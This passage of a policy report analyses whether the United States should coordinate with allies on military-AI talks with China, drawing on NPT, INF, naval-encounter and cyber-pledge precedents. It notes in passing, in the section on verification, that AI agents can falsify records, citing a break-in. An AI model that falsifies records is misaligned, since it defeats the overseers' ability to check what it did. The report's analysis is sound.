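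The "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) are building shared infrastructure. At a summit in Washington in May 2026, they made what the Department of War's *Forging the Digital Battlespace* (2026) calls a binding commitment to use one platform, Project Arcadia, for AI and command data. They planned to meet again in Sydney in November.

#### Fighting together under different rules

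Allies have fought together under different rules for decades. The United States never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it fought in Afghanistan beside allies that had. Each country kept its own restrictions, and planners assigned it tasks it could lawfully carry out. Planners could presumably do the same if allies had different rules on military AI.

This works well for a mine, because an officer can see what it is and refuse to lay it. An AI recommendation is harder to refuse, because it may reach an ally as a dot on a map, with no sign of which model produced it or whether that model was tested for the terrain. Allies can keep different policies on when to strike only if the information they exchange includes these details, so they need common labels and test records more than a common definition of human control.

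### British warheads and German drones

The United States cannot make promises for Britain or France. Stokes, Scharre and Wallin suggested in Breaking Defense that Trump and Xi extend the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it. They note that Britain and France have already made similar statements.

That last point is also an objection, because if Britain and France have promised human control, another signature adds little, and China worries far more about the American arsenal than about theirs. Britain and France become important once negotiators go beyond a one-sentence pledge. If the United States offered to tell China which parts of its nuclear command chain use AI, Britain would want to see the offer before China did. Britain draws its submarine missiles from a stock that it shares with the United States,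 so the disclosure might also reveal something about British systems. France's forces are more independent, and if China asked for French information in return, only France could provide it.

The argument that the United States needs its allies is weaker when it comes to companies that make military AI. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, who now runs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said that NATO and Five Eyes partners lack American resources, experience and scale. If he is right, an agreement covering only American and Chinese systems would include most of the military AI that matters.

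The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) points out that the remark omits work under way in Europe. The German company Helsing has raised €450 million to develop defence technology, and Munich-based ARX is building land drones in Britain. Ukraine, with far less money, has fielded cheap autonomous systems and improves them every few weeks. Scale matters for building the most capable models, but a cheap drone that attacks the wrong ship can start a crisis as easily as an expensive one.

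Allied weakness could even make an agreement easier to reach. The Next Web expects that allies who learn military AI from the United States will end up with the same suppliers and technical choices. American design rules would then reach them through the equipment they buy, without negotiation. The buyers would still decide how to use it, though. The Political Declaration's sentence on exports might have attached conditions to the sale, but it was removed in 2023.

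### How much numbers impress Beijing

Stokes told the congressional commission that military AI, unlike most fields, has no inherited rules, so whoever builds a coalition now can shape the rules. He called talks with China "just one pillar" of his strategy. CNAS had already recommended starting with America's closest allies in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), soon after Washington issued the Political Declaration alone. A year later, CNAS (2024) urged the State Department to sign up the most critical military allies that had not yet joined and to seek agreement on the nuclear clause.

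The evidence that China is influenced by how many countries support a commitment is weak. More than 50 governments endorsed the Political Declaration, but China did not. It did agree to human control over nuclear weapons when the United States alone raised the matter in Lima. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, suspect that China stayed out of the declaration because it did not want to limit its military options. More endorsements would not change that motive. They might still increase the pressure on China to join, but the Chinese government has shown that it can withstand such pressure.

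Undecided governments are a more promising audience, and China is courting them too. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. A government that depends on Chinese technology has a reason to listen to Beijing on related questions, even though an AI partnership is not a promise about weapons. Western governments have also made efforts. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into G7 discussions that included sharing reports of AI incidents.

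For that audience, who supports the principles probably matters more than how many do. Russia already calls them an exclusively Western approach, and another NATO member's signature would only help it argue this. Kenya or Singapore is a more useful supporter because neither belongs to an American alliance.

The premise also assumes that Washington agrees with its allies, but it has not done so on most texts since 2025. A large coalition can hardly strengthen the American position while it supports a different one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* therefore advises middle powers to continue with REAIM regardless of how far the United States and China take part. It acknowledges that this could make a broad international consensus less likely.

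### Whether allies can hold Washington to its word

American policy on AI is easy to reverse. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* observes that the people running the relevant agencies change with each administration, so there is often no one to carry out leaders' pledges. Allies might provide continuity. Their officials remember what Washington promised, and a president who broke the promise would annoy governments whose help he needs elsewhere.

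The second Trump administration's record is mostly evidence against this idea. Washington has rejected a REAIM text and a UN resolution on military AI that most of its allies supported, although it had backed similar texts before 2025. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) reports that the Biden administration had found the first REAIM text too general and hoped to define irresponsible behaviour in much more detail. The third REAIM summit produced a more detailed text, but Washington refused to sign it.

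The administration never formally left the Political Declaration. Fifty endorsements may have made withdrawal embarrassing, or nobody may have bothered to withdraw from something that demanded so little. The Council on Foreign Relations describes help for other countries as work "previously done" under the declaration, which suggests that this work has lapsed even though the United States still formally endorses the declaration.

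Some allied arrangements did continue after the change of president. AUKUS has grown, NATO has opened its test ranges, and the Five Eyes countries have committed to Arcadia. Unlike the declarations, these arrangements have equipment, budgets and officers who would notice if they stopped. An ally that wants to bind the United States would therefore do better to share a testing range than to sign another declaration.

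But these arrangements also suited Trump, who wants stronger allies and faster adoption of AI. His administration might have kept all of them without feeling obliged to. Supporting the premise would require a case in which an administration disliked a commitment but kept it for the sake of its allies, and there has been no clear example since 2025. Human control over nuclear weapons does not qualify, because the Trump administration appears to agree with it.

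Instead of keeping the United States to its commitments, allies that doubt its reliability may become less willing to make their own. Delegates in A Coruña told Reuters that such doubts had made some governments hesitate to sign. Congress could do more than allies to bind a president by putting the rule in a statute, as the Senate committee's draft bill would do with "appropriate levels of human judgment".

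### The case for leaving allies out

The opposing view is that the two leading powers can settle the main dangers between themselves and should do so now. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practice on subjects such as cybersecurity and unreliable systems. Nothing would be negotiated, and export controls would not be discussed. Engineers from the two countries could compare tests without the approval of allies such as Japan. Some Chinese academics also like the bilateral format. Fudan University (2026) welcomed the May summit for bringing AI into a more pragmatic bilateral framework.

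Camp and Bachman argue that the United States and China can take one narrow issue at a time instead of negotiating a sweeping text, as they did with nuclear weapons in 2024. They treat allies mainly as a fallback, suggesting that Washington turn to Britain and Japan if rivalry makes talks with China impossible.

They chose Britain because it has worked with the United States on AI safety, including testing and staff exchanges, and because it doubts the value of broad multilateral texts. It joined Washington in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Japan prefers light regulation, led the G7's work on rules for generative AI, and shares American worries about Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

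Britain and Japan are sensible partners, but they are no substitute for China. A British promise to keep humans in charge does not help an American officer interpret what a Chinese drone is doing. Camp and Bachman's reasons for involving the two countries have little to do with military danger, since they mention neither Britain's nuclear weapons nor Japan's proximity to where an incident is most likely. Those are better reasons to involve them, and they apply whether or not the talks with China succeed. Britain and Japan have also become less politically aligned with the United States since the paper appeared in April 2025, because both endorsed the A Coruña text that the United States refused to endorse.

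Critics of consultation also worry about delay. Drafting a common text with allies is slow, as NATO's certification standard shows, but telling them about a proposal and hearing their objections might take only a few days. The United States and China were slow to agree on an incident channel even without allies involved, so there is little reason to blame allies for the pace so far.

Some evidence suggests that allies would water down a position. The Political Declaration lost its nuclear clause when other governments joined, although those governments did not object to the restraint itself. Allies could also push for more than Washington or Beijing will accept, as France, Germany and Italy have done on autonomous weapons. Either problem arises only if allies have to approve the text, because a government that merely consults them can ignore their advice.

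The risk of leaks is harder to judge. Each additional government consulted means more people know the American negotiating position, and a government that feared a bargain at its expense might leak on purpose. The United States can limit the risk by consulting few governments and telling each only what concerns it. It already plans to put command data on a platform shared with four allies, so it would be inconsistent to assume that none of them can be trusted with information about a hotline.

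### Where consultation is enough

The danger near allied territory mostly justifies consultation rather than a common policy on autonomous weapons. Washington and Tokyo need named contacts and a quick way to find out what an allied drone was doing, and they can have both while keeping different policies. The exception is a rule for peacetime encounters, such as Kahl's pledge on human authorisation, which would be much less useful if only some of the forces in the area followed it.

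Britain and France need to hear in advance about any nuclear proposal that could affect them. Their agreement becomes essential only if the talks turn to how British and French command systems work. In that case, a text agreed by the nuclear powers would be more useful than one agreed by fifty allies. For allied makers of AI, consultation and conditions on American exports would probably be enough for now.

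The best argument for common rules is that allies conduct combined operations. Allies that exchange models and targets need to know how each model was tested, when retraining makes the old test results invalid, and which machine produced a recommendation. NATO and AUKUS have begun this work and can continue it whatever happens with China. But these rules would be closer to technical instructions than to the statement of shared principles that Hass and Kahl had in mind, and most of them would not reassure Beijing.

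Winning over undecided governments requires broad shared principles. The coalition would have to reach well beyond treaty allies, and the United States would have to endorse the same text as everyone else. The hope of binding future presidents is a weak reason for a framework, because the current president has abandoned shared texts with no obvious penalty.

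## What earlier arms and security talks show

The United States consulted its allies while negotiating with the Soviet Union over the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s and over missiles in Europe in the 1980s. It reached two other agreements largely without them, on naval encounters with the Soviet Union in 1972 and on commercial hacking with China in 2015. These cases show what allies contributed and how they reacted when Washington left them out. All four sets of talks ended in an agreement, however, and the lessons from talks that collapsed might be different.

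### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The Soviet Union cared most about getting that promise from West Germany. The United States had been offering West Germany a part in the Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that NATO members would run together. The Americans hoped that a share in NATO's weapons would stop the West Germans from wanting their own, but the Soviets thought it would bring West Germany closer to having its own.

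For a while, US loyalty to West Germany blocked a nuclear non-proliferation treaty with the Soviet Union. The United States consulted NATO in July 1965 and in August proposed a treaty that left room for a shared NATO nuclear force. A month later the Soviets replied with a draft that ruled one out. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, describes how President Lyndon Johnson escaped the deadlock by giving up on "hardware", meaning jointly held weapons, and offering "software", meaning a regular place for allies in planning how NATO would use American ones. In late September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected hardware any longer. That same week, American and Soviet diplomats in New York drafted the articles that ban the transfer of nuclear weapons. In December NATO created its Nuclear Planning Group, with a permanent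 West German seat.

Each set of talks helped the other. Soviet objections pushed NATO to settle a long-running argument, and the planning group gave West Germany something in return for what it was losing.

The order in which Washington consulted people did a lot of damage, though. On 18 October 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk decided to show Moscow the new wording before raising it with Bonn or the other allies, according to an internal American memo, Moser's *Consultations with the FRG* (1967). Rusk saw no point in stirring up the allies until he knew the Soviets were serious, and reasoned that nothing would be final until the allies had been heard. (Alberque's timeline has the text reaching NATO's council three days earlier. Moser was writing within months and conceding an awkward point, so the memo is probably the better guide.)

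West Germans were furious about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hughes (1967), in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a State Department intelligence report, found a widespread suspicion that the superpowers had made a deal without Bonn's knowledge. Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty a "super-Yalta", after the 1945 conference at which the great powers discussed Europe's future. Earlier consultation would not have satisfied everyone. Hughes suspected that some critics simply wanted to keep open the possibility of a German bomb.

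Washington then spent months repairing the damage. An American negotiator answered twelve West German questions in Bonn in January 1967, and officials condensed the replies into four written answers for all the allies. According to these answers, the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, so NATO members could keep planning together and hosting American weapons. In April the Americans gave the same paper to the Soviets, who made no comment. Washington wanted this silence because a public contradiction from Moscow would have given the treaty's German and Italian opponents a pretext.

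West Germany also changed the text. Malin (1967), in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a briefing paper for the American delegation to Konrad Adenauer's funeral, reports that most of the latest revisions answered German requests. One concerned inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An earlier draft would have imposed them automatically if the IAEA had not reached an agreement with Euratom, Western Europe's own nuclear agency, within three years. On 19 April the West Germans proposed a sentence that only required the two agencies to agree by then, and the United States accepted it the next day.

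Inspections remained the hardest problem. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens, and German critics feared industrial espionage. Moscow insisted on IAEA inspections. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts with the inspection article left blank.

In *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (2006), the American negotiator George Bunn describes how the delegations filled the gap. Neither side had permission to change its position, he writes, so a few diplomats who had got to know each other on mountain walks near Geneva worked out a text informally. The Americans reported it to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. The text let countries make inspection agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom could keep its own inspectors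 while the IAEA checked their work. NATO members reviewed the text and secured changes. Euratom's members, apart from France, later signed the treaty but delayed ratifying it until they had negotiated inspection rules they could accept.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It has not stopped every country from acquiring nuclear weapons, but nine countries have them today, fewer than the 25 John F. Kennedy had feared there might be by the 1970s.

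The comparison with AI is limited because the treaty was largely about what America's allies could do, and it would have achieved little without West Germany's signature. The United States and China can set up a hotline without any other country signing. The precedent would matter much more if they tried to restrict who may buy military AI or to inspect laboratories, because allied companies would then have to comply. The four written answers are easier to copy. After Shenzhen, the allies had three versions of the American promise from Bessent and no Chinese version.

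### Missiles in Europe

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit most of Western Europe but not the United States. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt feared that this would weaken the American promise to defend Europe. American officials thought their existing forces were adequate and agreed to act mainly to calm the Europeans, according to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012).

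In December 1979, NATO announced "two parallel and complementary approaches" (NATO, 1979). It would prepare to station 572 American missiles in five European countries from 1983, and the United States would offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. The allies would follow the negotiations through a special group, but only the United States would negotiate with the Soviets.

The allies still influenced what the Americans proposed. Schmidt's government spent 1981 lobbying for the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. Geiger notes in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that the idea had unlikely supporters in the Pentagon, where hawks liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, and in 1983 Schmidt's successor, Helmut Kohl, pressed for compromise offers to show the European public that Washington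 was trying. The Americans made three. Britain, meanwhile, supported an allied position despite deep misgivings, as Barton found in *"The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies"?*.

Accounts differ on how good the consultation was. Bohlen and colleagues, who include a former deputy negotiator, call the American positions "very much a collaborative product". Canada's NATO delegation was less impressed. In *Alliance Problems Over INF* (February 1986), it described a forum where allies could air their views but saw new American positions only right before the Soviets did. The delegation concluded, borrowing from Churchill, that this was the worst form of consultation except for all the others. Both accounts may be right, since Bonn plainly had influence over the broad aims while smaller allies probably had little over the details.

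The Soviets hoped that protests would stop the missiles from arriving. When the first ones reached West Germany in November 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks. They returned in 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty in December 1987 that eliminated every American and Soviet ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors also visited bases in allied countries, which required separate agreements with those governments. Bohlen and colleagues credit both allied solidarity and Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons. Solidarity alone probably would not have produced the treaty, since the allies were just as united in 1983.

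West Germany had lobbied for the missile treaty, but was divided when the talks succeeded. Chancellor Helmut Kohl wanted to keep some missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres, because without them most of the nuclear weapons left in Europe could only hit East or West Germany. Secretary of State George Shultz told NATO that the alternative to giving them up was to build new ones, which Kohl would have struggled to justify to voters. The treaty eliminated both these missiles and the longer-range class. West Germany also had 72 older missiles of its own, which Kohl eventually promised to scrap separately. The treaty did not cover British or French nuclear weapons.

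The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019 (Woodworth 2019). Russia had violated it, and *The INF Treaty*, a retrospective article, notes that other countries had been building up missiles that the treaty did not cover. A two-country ban on military AI would also leave other countries unrestricted from the start.

This is the best historical case for working with allies during talks with a rival, but it was missiles on allied soil that persuaded Moscow, which no declaration of principles would have done. Washington has no obvious equivalent in military AI, since an offer to cancel a weapon has value only if the other side can tell that the weapon is gone.

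### Encounters at sea

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from colliding or provoking each other. Their allies had no part in the agreement. The two navies met every year to review the past year's encounters, and at the first meeting they extended the rules to protect merchant ships. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents fell substantially over the first decade. Relations between Washington and Moscow also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not account for the whole decline.

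The INCSEA meetings continued when relations got worse. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that an American delegation went to Moscow in 1980 to discuss incidents such as one involving the landing ship Harlan County. The Americans showed their displeasure by skipping the lavish outings. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows that the meetings were still being held three decades after the Soviet Union ended.

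Regular meetings did not guarantee good behaviour, though they gave American admirals a scheduled chance to complain. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported that the two navies reaffirmed the agreement in June 2016, around the time of two close encounters between Russian forces and American warships in the Mediterranean.

The agreement also did not protect allies. After the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations. The Japanese ships had no such agreement to invoke. Britain signed its own with Moscow in 1986, and Japan did in 1993.

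In the Pacific, a multilateral agreement on naval encounters came before a bilateral one between the United States and China. In April 2014, 21 navies, including those of the United States, China, Japan and the Philippines, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code is voluntary, gives ships standard signals, and discourages provocations such as aiming a gun or a fire-control radar at another vessel. That November, the United States and China signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters that drew on the code. Washington could therefore use a common set of rules with its allies and China. However, the code does not cover coast guards, and China often uses its coast guard in disputes with the Philippines.

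There is little good evidence that the 2014 agreements made encounters safer. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The total was nearly 300 when intercepts of allied and partner aircraft were included. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts of American aircraft after Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks. But in May 2024 a Chinese fighter released flares in front of an Australian navy helicopter over the Yellow Sea. One incident proves little, but calmer relations between Washington and Beijing evidently do not always extend to allies.

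Some Americans never thought the Soviet model would suit China. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an older article, argues that such an agreement would give undue status to a navy without global reach, and that the two countries interpret the law of the sea in opposite ways. China's navy has since grown enough that the first objection no longer applies. The second still holds, because a captain who thinks the other ship has no right to be there is less likely to give way.

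This case is the closest of the four to the problem of the stray drone. A rule about keeping a safe distance works whether a sailor or a computer is steering. But an uncrewed vessel has no captain aboard to answer a radio call or to explain the vessel's actions at the next annual review, and its software may have changed by then.

### The promise about commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not restrict ordinary spying on governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between commercial theft and ordinary spying.

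Washington had promoted the idea for years, but it spread within weeks once Xi accepted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* describes a similar agreement between Britain and China, a report that Germany would sign one too, and the G20's acceptance of the norm that November. Meserole expected the same order for AI, with the two leading powers agreeing first and others following. The allies gave up nothing for a promise that Britain or Germany would have had trouble getting alone.

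For a while China seemed to comply. The security company FireEye counted 60 network break-ins in February 2013 by the Chinese groups it tracked, and fewer than ten in May 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. A senior American law-enforcement official confirmed the trend.

Well over half of the fall came before the agreement, according to figures in The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, which puts the number at just over 30 by early 2015 and around two dozen by the time of the agreement. Washington was also threatening sanctions in the summer of 2015. FireEye could count only what it detected, and the remaining hackers may have become better at hiding. Fortune (2016) reported that at least two American companies had been hacked that year, though FireEye saw no sign of stolen data. It also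 reported that the Obama administration was not ready to declare China fully compliant.

Sceptics thought the change was a temporary shift in tactics. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* noted that China had never admitted to the hacking it was now promising to avoid, so it had little to lose by breaking the promise. In November 2018 the United States accused China of breaking it, according to Reuters' *US accuses China of violating an anti-cyber espionage bilateral agreement* (2018).

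The British and G20 versions did not prevent this. Agreement among many governments made the norm more widely known, but gave China no strong new reason to observe it once relations with Washington had deteriorated. This case is probably the most relevant precedent for AI, since it involves the same two countries and a promise about software. It suggests that such a promise can hold for a year or two and help allies in the meantime.

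### What the successes had in common

All four agreements were narrow because they left out whatever one side could not give up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them, which let NATO keep its nuclear-sharing arrangements. The missile treaty did not cover weapons launched from ships and aircraft, and the hacking pledge did not cover traditional espionage. Biden and Xi's sentence on nuclear weapons is also narrow, since it concerns a single decision. The phrase "major military actions" is too broad, at least until someone lists the actions it covers.

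Regular meetings helped most when the people who did the work attended them. Naval officers kept meeting through crises that stopped other talks, because both fleets would still be at sea the next day. The commission that handled complaints under the missile treaty, however, had not met for nine years by 2012. More meetings might not have saved the treaty, since the Russian government wanted the missiles, but they would have given the two sides a place to argue about them.

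Whether Washington had to involve allies depended mostly on what the agreement required of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required their signatures and the missile treaty depended on their territory, so Washington consulted them on both, and ran into trouble when it started late. The naval and hacking agreements required nothing from allies, and Washington concluded both without much help from them. This fits the earlier conclusion that an AI hotline requires less from Tokyo than a peacetime rule for drones would.

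Finally, in every case each side had some way, however imperfect, of noticing when the other broke the rules. Of the features these talks shared, this is the hardest to reproduce.

### Why software is harder to observe

Missiles are large objects that inspectors can count. Satellites can photograph their launchers, and cutting up a missile destroys it permanently. Reckless conduct by a ship's captain is even easier to monitor, because the crew it endangers can see it.

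An army can copy a targeting model in minutes, so it could delete the original in front of inspectors and keep a spare. Inspectors also can't tell from the outside of a drone whether it needs a person's approval before it fires. Even if they watched it wait for approval, a software update could change that overnight. CNAS warned in 2021 that the move from hardware to software could make it harder for governments to judge each other's strength, and so easier to miscalculate. It also raised the opposite possibility, that AI would improve intelligence agencies' work so much that armies could hide less. That may help with counting drones, but it is much less likely to reveal how their software is set.

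Bunn recalls that negotiators in the 1960s saw no good way to check whether one country had secretly given another a bomb design, because information is easy to pass on. They had inspectors track uranium and plutonium instead. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chips that train the largest models. Counting those chips might reveal a huge new training project but not a drone's targeting software, which can run on far more ordinary hardware.

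Secrecy also affects the two sides unequally. In 1965 Rusk told the Soviets that they could learn 97 per cent of what they needed from America's open society, another 2 per cent from officials who could not keep their mouths shut, and the last 1 per cent from spies. Americans had no comparable access to information about the Soviet Union. The imbalance with China is similar today. Beijing can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and watch senators debate it, while Washington has far less information about China.

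The hacking agreement shows that outsiders can sometimes observe how software is used. Hackers leave traces because they have to enter somebody else's network, and private companies make money by finding those traces. Lawfare argues that this evidence encouraged China to comply, because it let outsiders recognise progress that neither government could easily prove. A promise about conduct that reaches the other side, such as how close a drone may come to a ship or which networks an AI agent may enter, can therefore produce evidence that both sides can examine. A promise that an officer in Beijing or Washington will think carefully before approving a target produces almost no such evidence, because the officer's own army keeps the records. AI agents can also falsify records, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

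## How the two tracks can help or obstruct each other

A US promise to China can affect allied forces even if the allies had no say in it. A joint allied text can make China either more willing or less willing to accept the same idea. Both effects have occurred since 2022 with the idea that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

### How they can help

Before American negotiators propose wording to China, they need to know what it would require of their own forces. If allies have already adopted the wording, lawyers in several governments have checked it for unwanted consequences, and officers may have tried it in exercises. The AUKUS partners could, for example, agree on a one-page form for reporting accidents with uncrewed systems that records the owner, the software version and whether a person was steering. The United States could then offer China almost the same form.

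General principles are harder to reuse. Allies can accept a phrase like "appropriate care" because they mostly trust one another to interpret it in good faith. A Chinese officer would probably see it as a loophole, as would an American officer who read it in a Chinese text.

Talks with Beijing can also help the allied and multilateral tracks. If the two strongest military powers accepted a limit, other governments would have less reason to fear being the only ones to follow it. Governments that avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing could also support it without offending either. The 2015 US–China promise on commercial hacking spread to other governments this way within weeks.

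Finally, a government that refuses or breaks a widely supported commitment may lose more standing than one that turns down a private request.

### The nuclear promise from 2021 to 2025

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended using both tracks. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission wanted key states to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", and Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China on AI's effect on crises.

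In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a joint promise that was broader than the commission's sentence, because it also covered the steps that inform a decision. In 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that the White House had already disclosed one Chinese refusal before Beijing declined, in September 2024, to endorse the REAIM Blueprint, which included a nuclear clause. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a shorter sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

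Before Lima, The Diplomat offered an explanation for Beijing's refusals to match Washington's promise that is a reason for caution about agreeing on everything with allies first. Washington had already committed itself publicly, so Beijing would gain nothing new by making the same promise and would appear to have been talked into following the Americans. American restrictions on AI chips gave it another reason to hold out for concessions. The article suggested a trade in which the United States would promise full human control over nuclear targeting and China would promise human involvement in the final decision. In Lima, Xi agreed to roughly what the article had proposed for China, but neither government has announced anything like the proposed American promise.

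The allied promise may have helped by making the idea familiar, but Xi did not accept its wording. Beijing may have found the longer clause too broad, or it may have preferred a bilateral statement to a text that Washington's partners had endorsed. The record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because the Blueprint also contained many commitments unrelated to nuclear weapons. Trump had also won the US election by the time of the Lima meeting, which may have changed Beijing's calculations.

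The bilateral sentence then gave the multilateral track limited help. Mexico and its co-sponsors cited it in the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which extended the principle to whole command systems and urged the nuclear powers to publish national policies affirming it. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution.

RSIS reports the reasons they gave. The United States, Britain and France said the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, which doesn't rule out that they also disliked its disarmament language. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, and China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan, which also abstained, complained that the sponsors had overlooked how differently these states run their systems and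 how much they disclose.

The shortest version of the promise has gained the most support among nuclear powers, while even the United States, Britain and France did not support a version covering whole command systems. A version covering "major military actions" would probably meet the same resistance, since armed forces take such actions far more often than they make nuclear decisions.

### When reputation changes the choice

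A simple game shows when a wider coalition could make restraint more attractive. Each of two governments can either show restraint, by holding back a new autonomous weapon until it has been tested properly, or race, by rushing it into service. The numbers are illustrative and show how well one government does, given its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
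| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each government does best if both show restraint and worst if it does so alone. Suppose those outcomes are worth 4 and 0 to it, while racing is worth 3 if its rival shows restraint and 2 if its rival also races. If p is the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if p is at least 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is only 50% likely to show restraint will race, even though it would prefer that neither did.

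Now suppose many governments support restraint, and a government that races loses 1 from its payoff through damage to its reputation. Racing is then worth only 1 + p, and the threshold for restraint falls to 1/3. The same cautious government, with its estimate of 1/2, will now restrain.

The result depends heavily on how tempting it is to cheat. If the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from racing is 2 + 3p before any loss of reputation and 1 + 3p after it. Restraint only matches the latter when p equals 1, so any doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice. A reputational loss of 1.5 instead of 1 would lower the threshold to 1/2. Concern for reputation is therefore better at deterring a country that races out of fear than one that races to exploit its rival's restraint, and people who think Beijing would exploit American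 restraint have reason to expect little from a coalition.

The penalty for racing applies only if outsiders detect it. If they would detect it one time in four, the expected penalty in the original game is 0.25, and the threshold falls only from 67 to 58 per cent. Untested software is much harder to spot than an untested missile, so the lower penalty is probably more realistic.

Allies might impose the penalty on Washington alone, since it depends on them and Beijing does not. China's threshold would stay at 2/3, but China would have more reason to expect American restraint, which could change its choice. But so far, Washington has faced no obvious penalty for abandoning shared texts.

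The model treats the choice as a single event, but real governments can watch each other for years and retaliate. It also makes restraint all or nothing and gives both sides the same payoffs. It includes allies only as a source of embarrassment, although they have their own drones.

The most serious omission is that forming a coalition can change p, Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington will show restraint. Suppose Beijing starts at 50 per cent, then takes the coalition for a hostile bloc and lowers its estimate to 30 per cent. Even though the threshold has fallen to 1/3, Beijing's estimate is now below it, so Beijing still races.

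### Allies' fear of a private deal

The summit in Washington in September 2026 made some Europeans feel shut out. An opinion article in The Brussels Times described a "G2" that manages its own incidents while the United States runs one club for its allies and China another for the Global South. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had just endorsed a slower pace for AI development, and eight EU member states had backed a call at the UN to control the most advanced models. Neither seems to have affected what Trump and Xi discussed.

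That complaint is mainly about civilian AI and European influence, and a country can be safe without attending every meeting. Allies have a better case for objecting when a US–China understanding would reveal information about their own military plans or technology. Kahl has suggested that Washington give Beijing advance notice of exercises with AI-enabled forces. Many of those exercises would include Japan or Australia, so the notices would also disclose their training plans. Similarly, if Washington reported a fault in a model that the AUKUS partners had developed together, it would reveal information about British and Australian software.

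An ally that expects this can quietly obstruct the talks. It can refuse to share its own incident data with Washington or keep its best systems out of joint exercises, which would leave the Americans less able to explain an accident to anyone. West Germany's anger over the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that it can be enough for an ally to hear about a negotiating text after the rival does.

Trump's administration sometimes raises allied interests with Beijing. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that before the Shenzhen meeting Washington pressed China to export more rare earths to the United States and to allies such as Japan. It is easier to bargain on an ally's behalf over minerals than over military software, because Japan would willingly tell China how much of the minerals it needs.

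### Beijing and "small circles"

China objects to allied rules because of both who writes them and what they would do. At the A Coruña summit, Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, said that weapons must always remain under human control, urged countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", and wanted the UN to play its part. China then declined to sign the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates his remarks and a commentary by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily.

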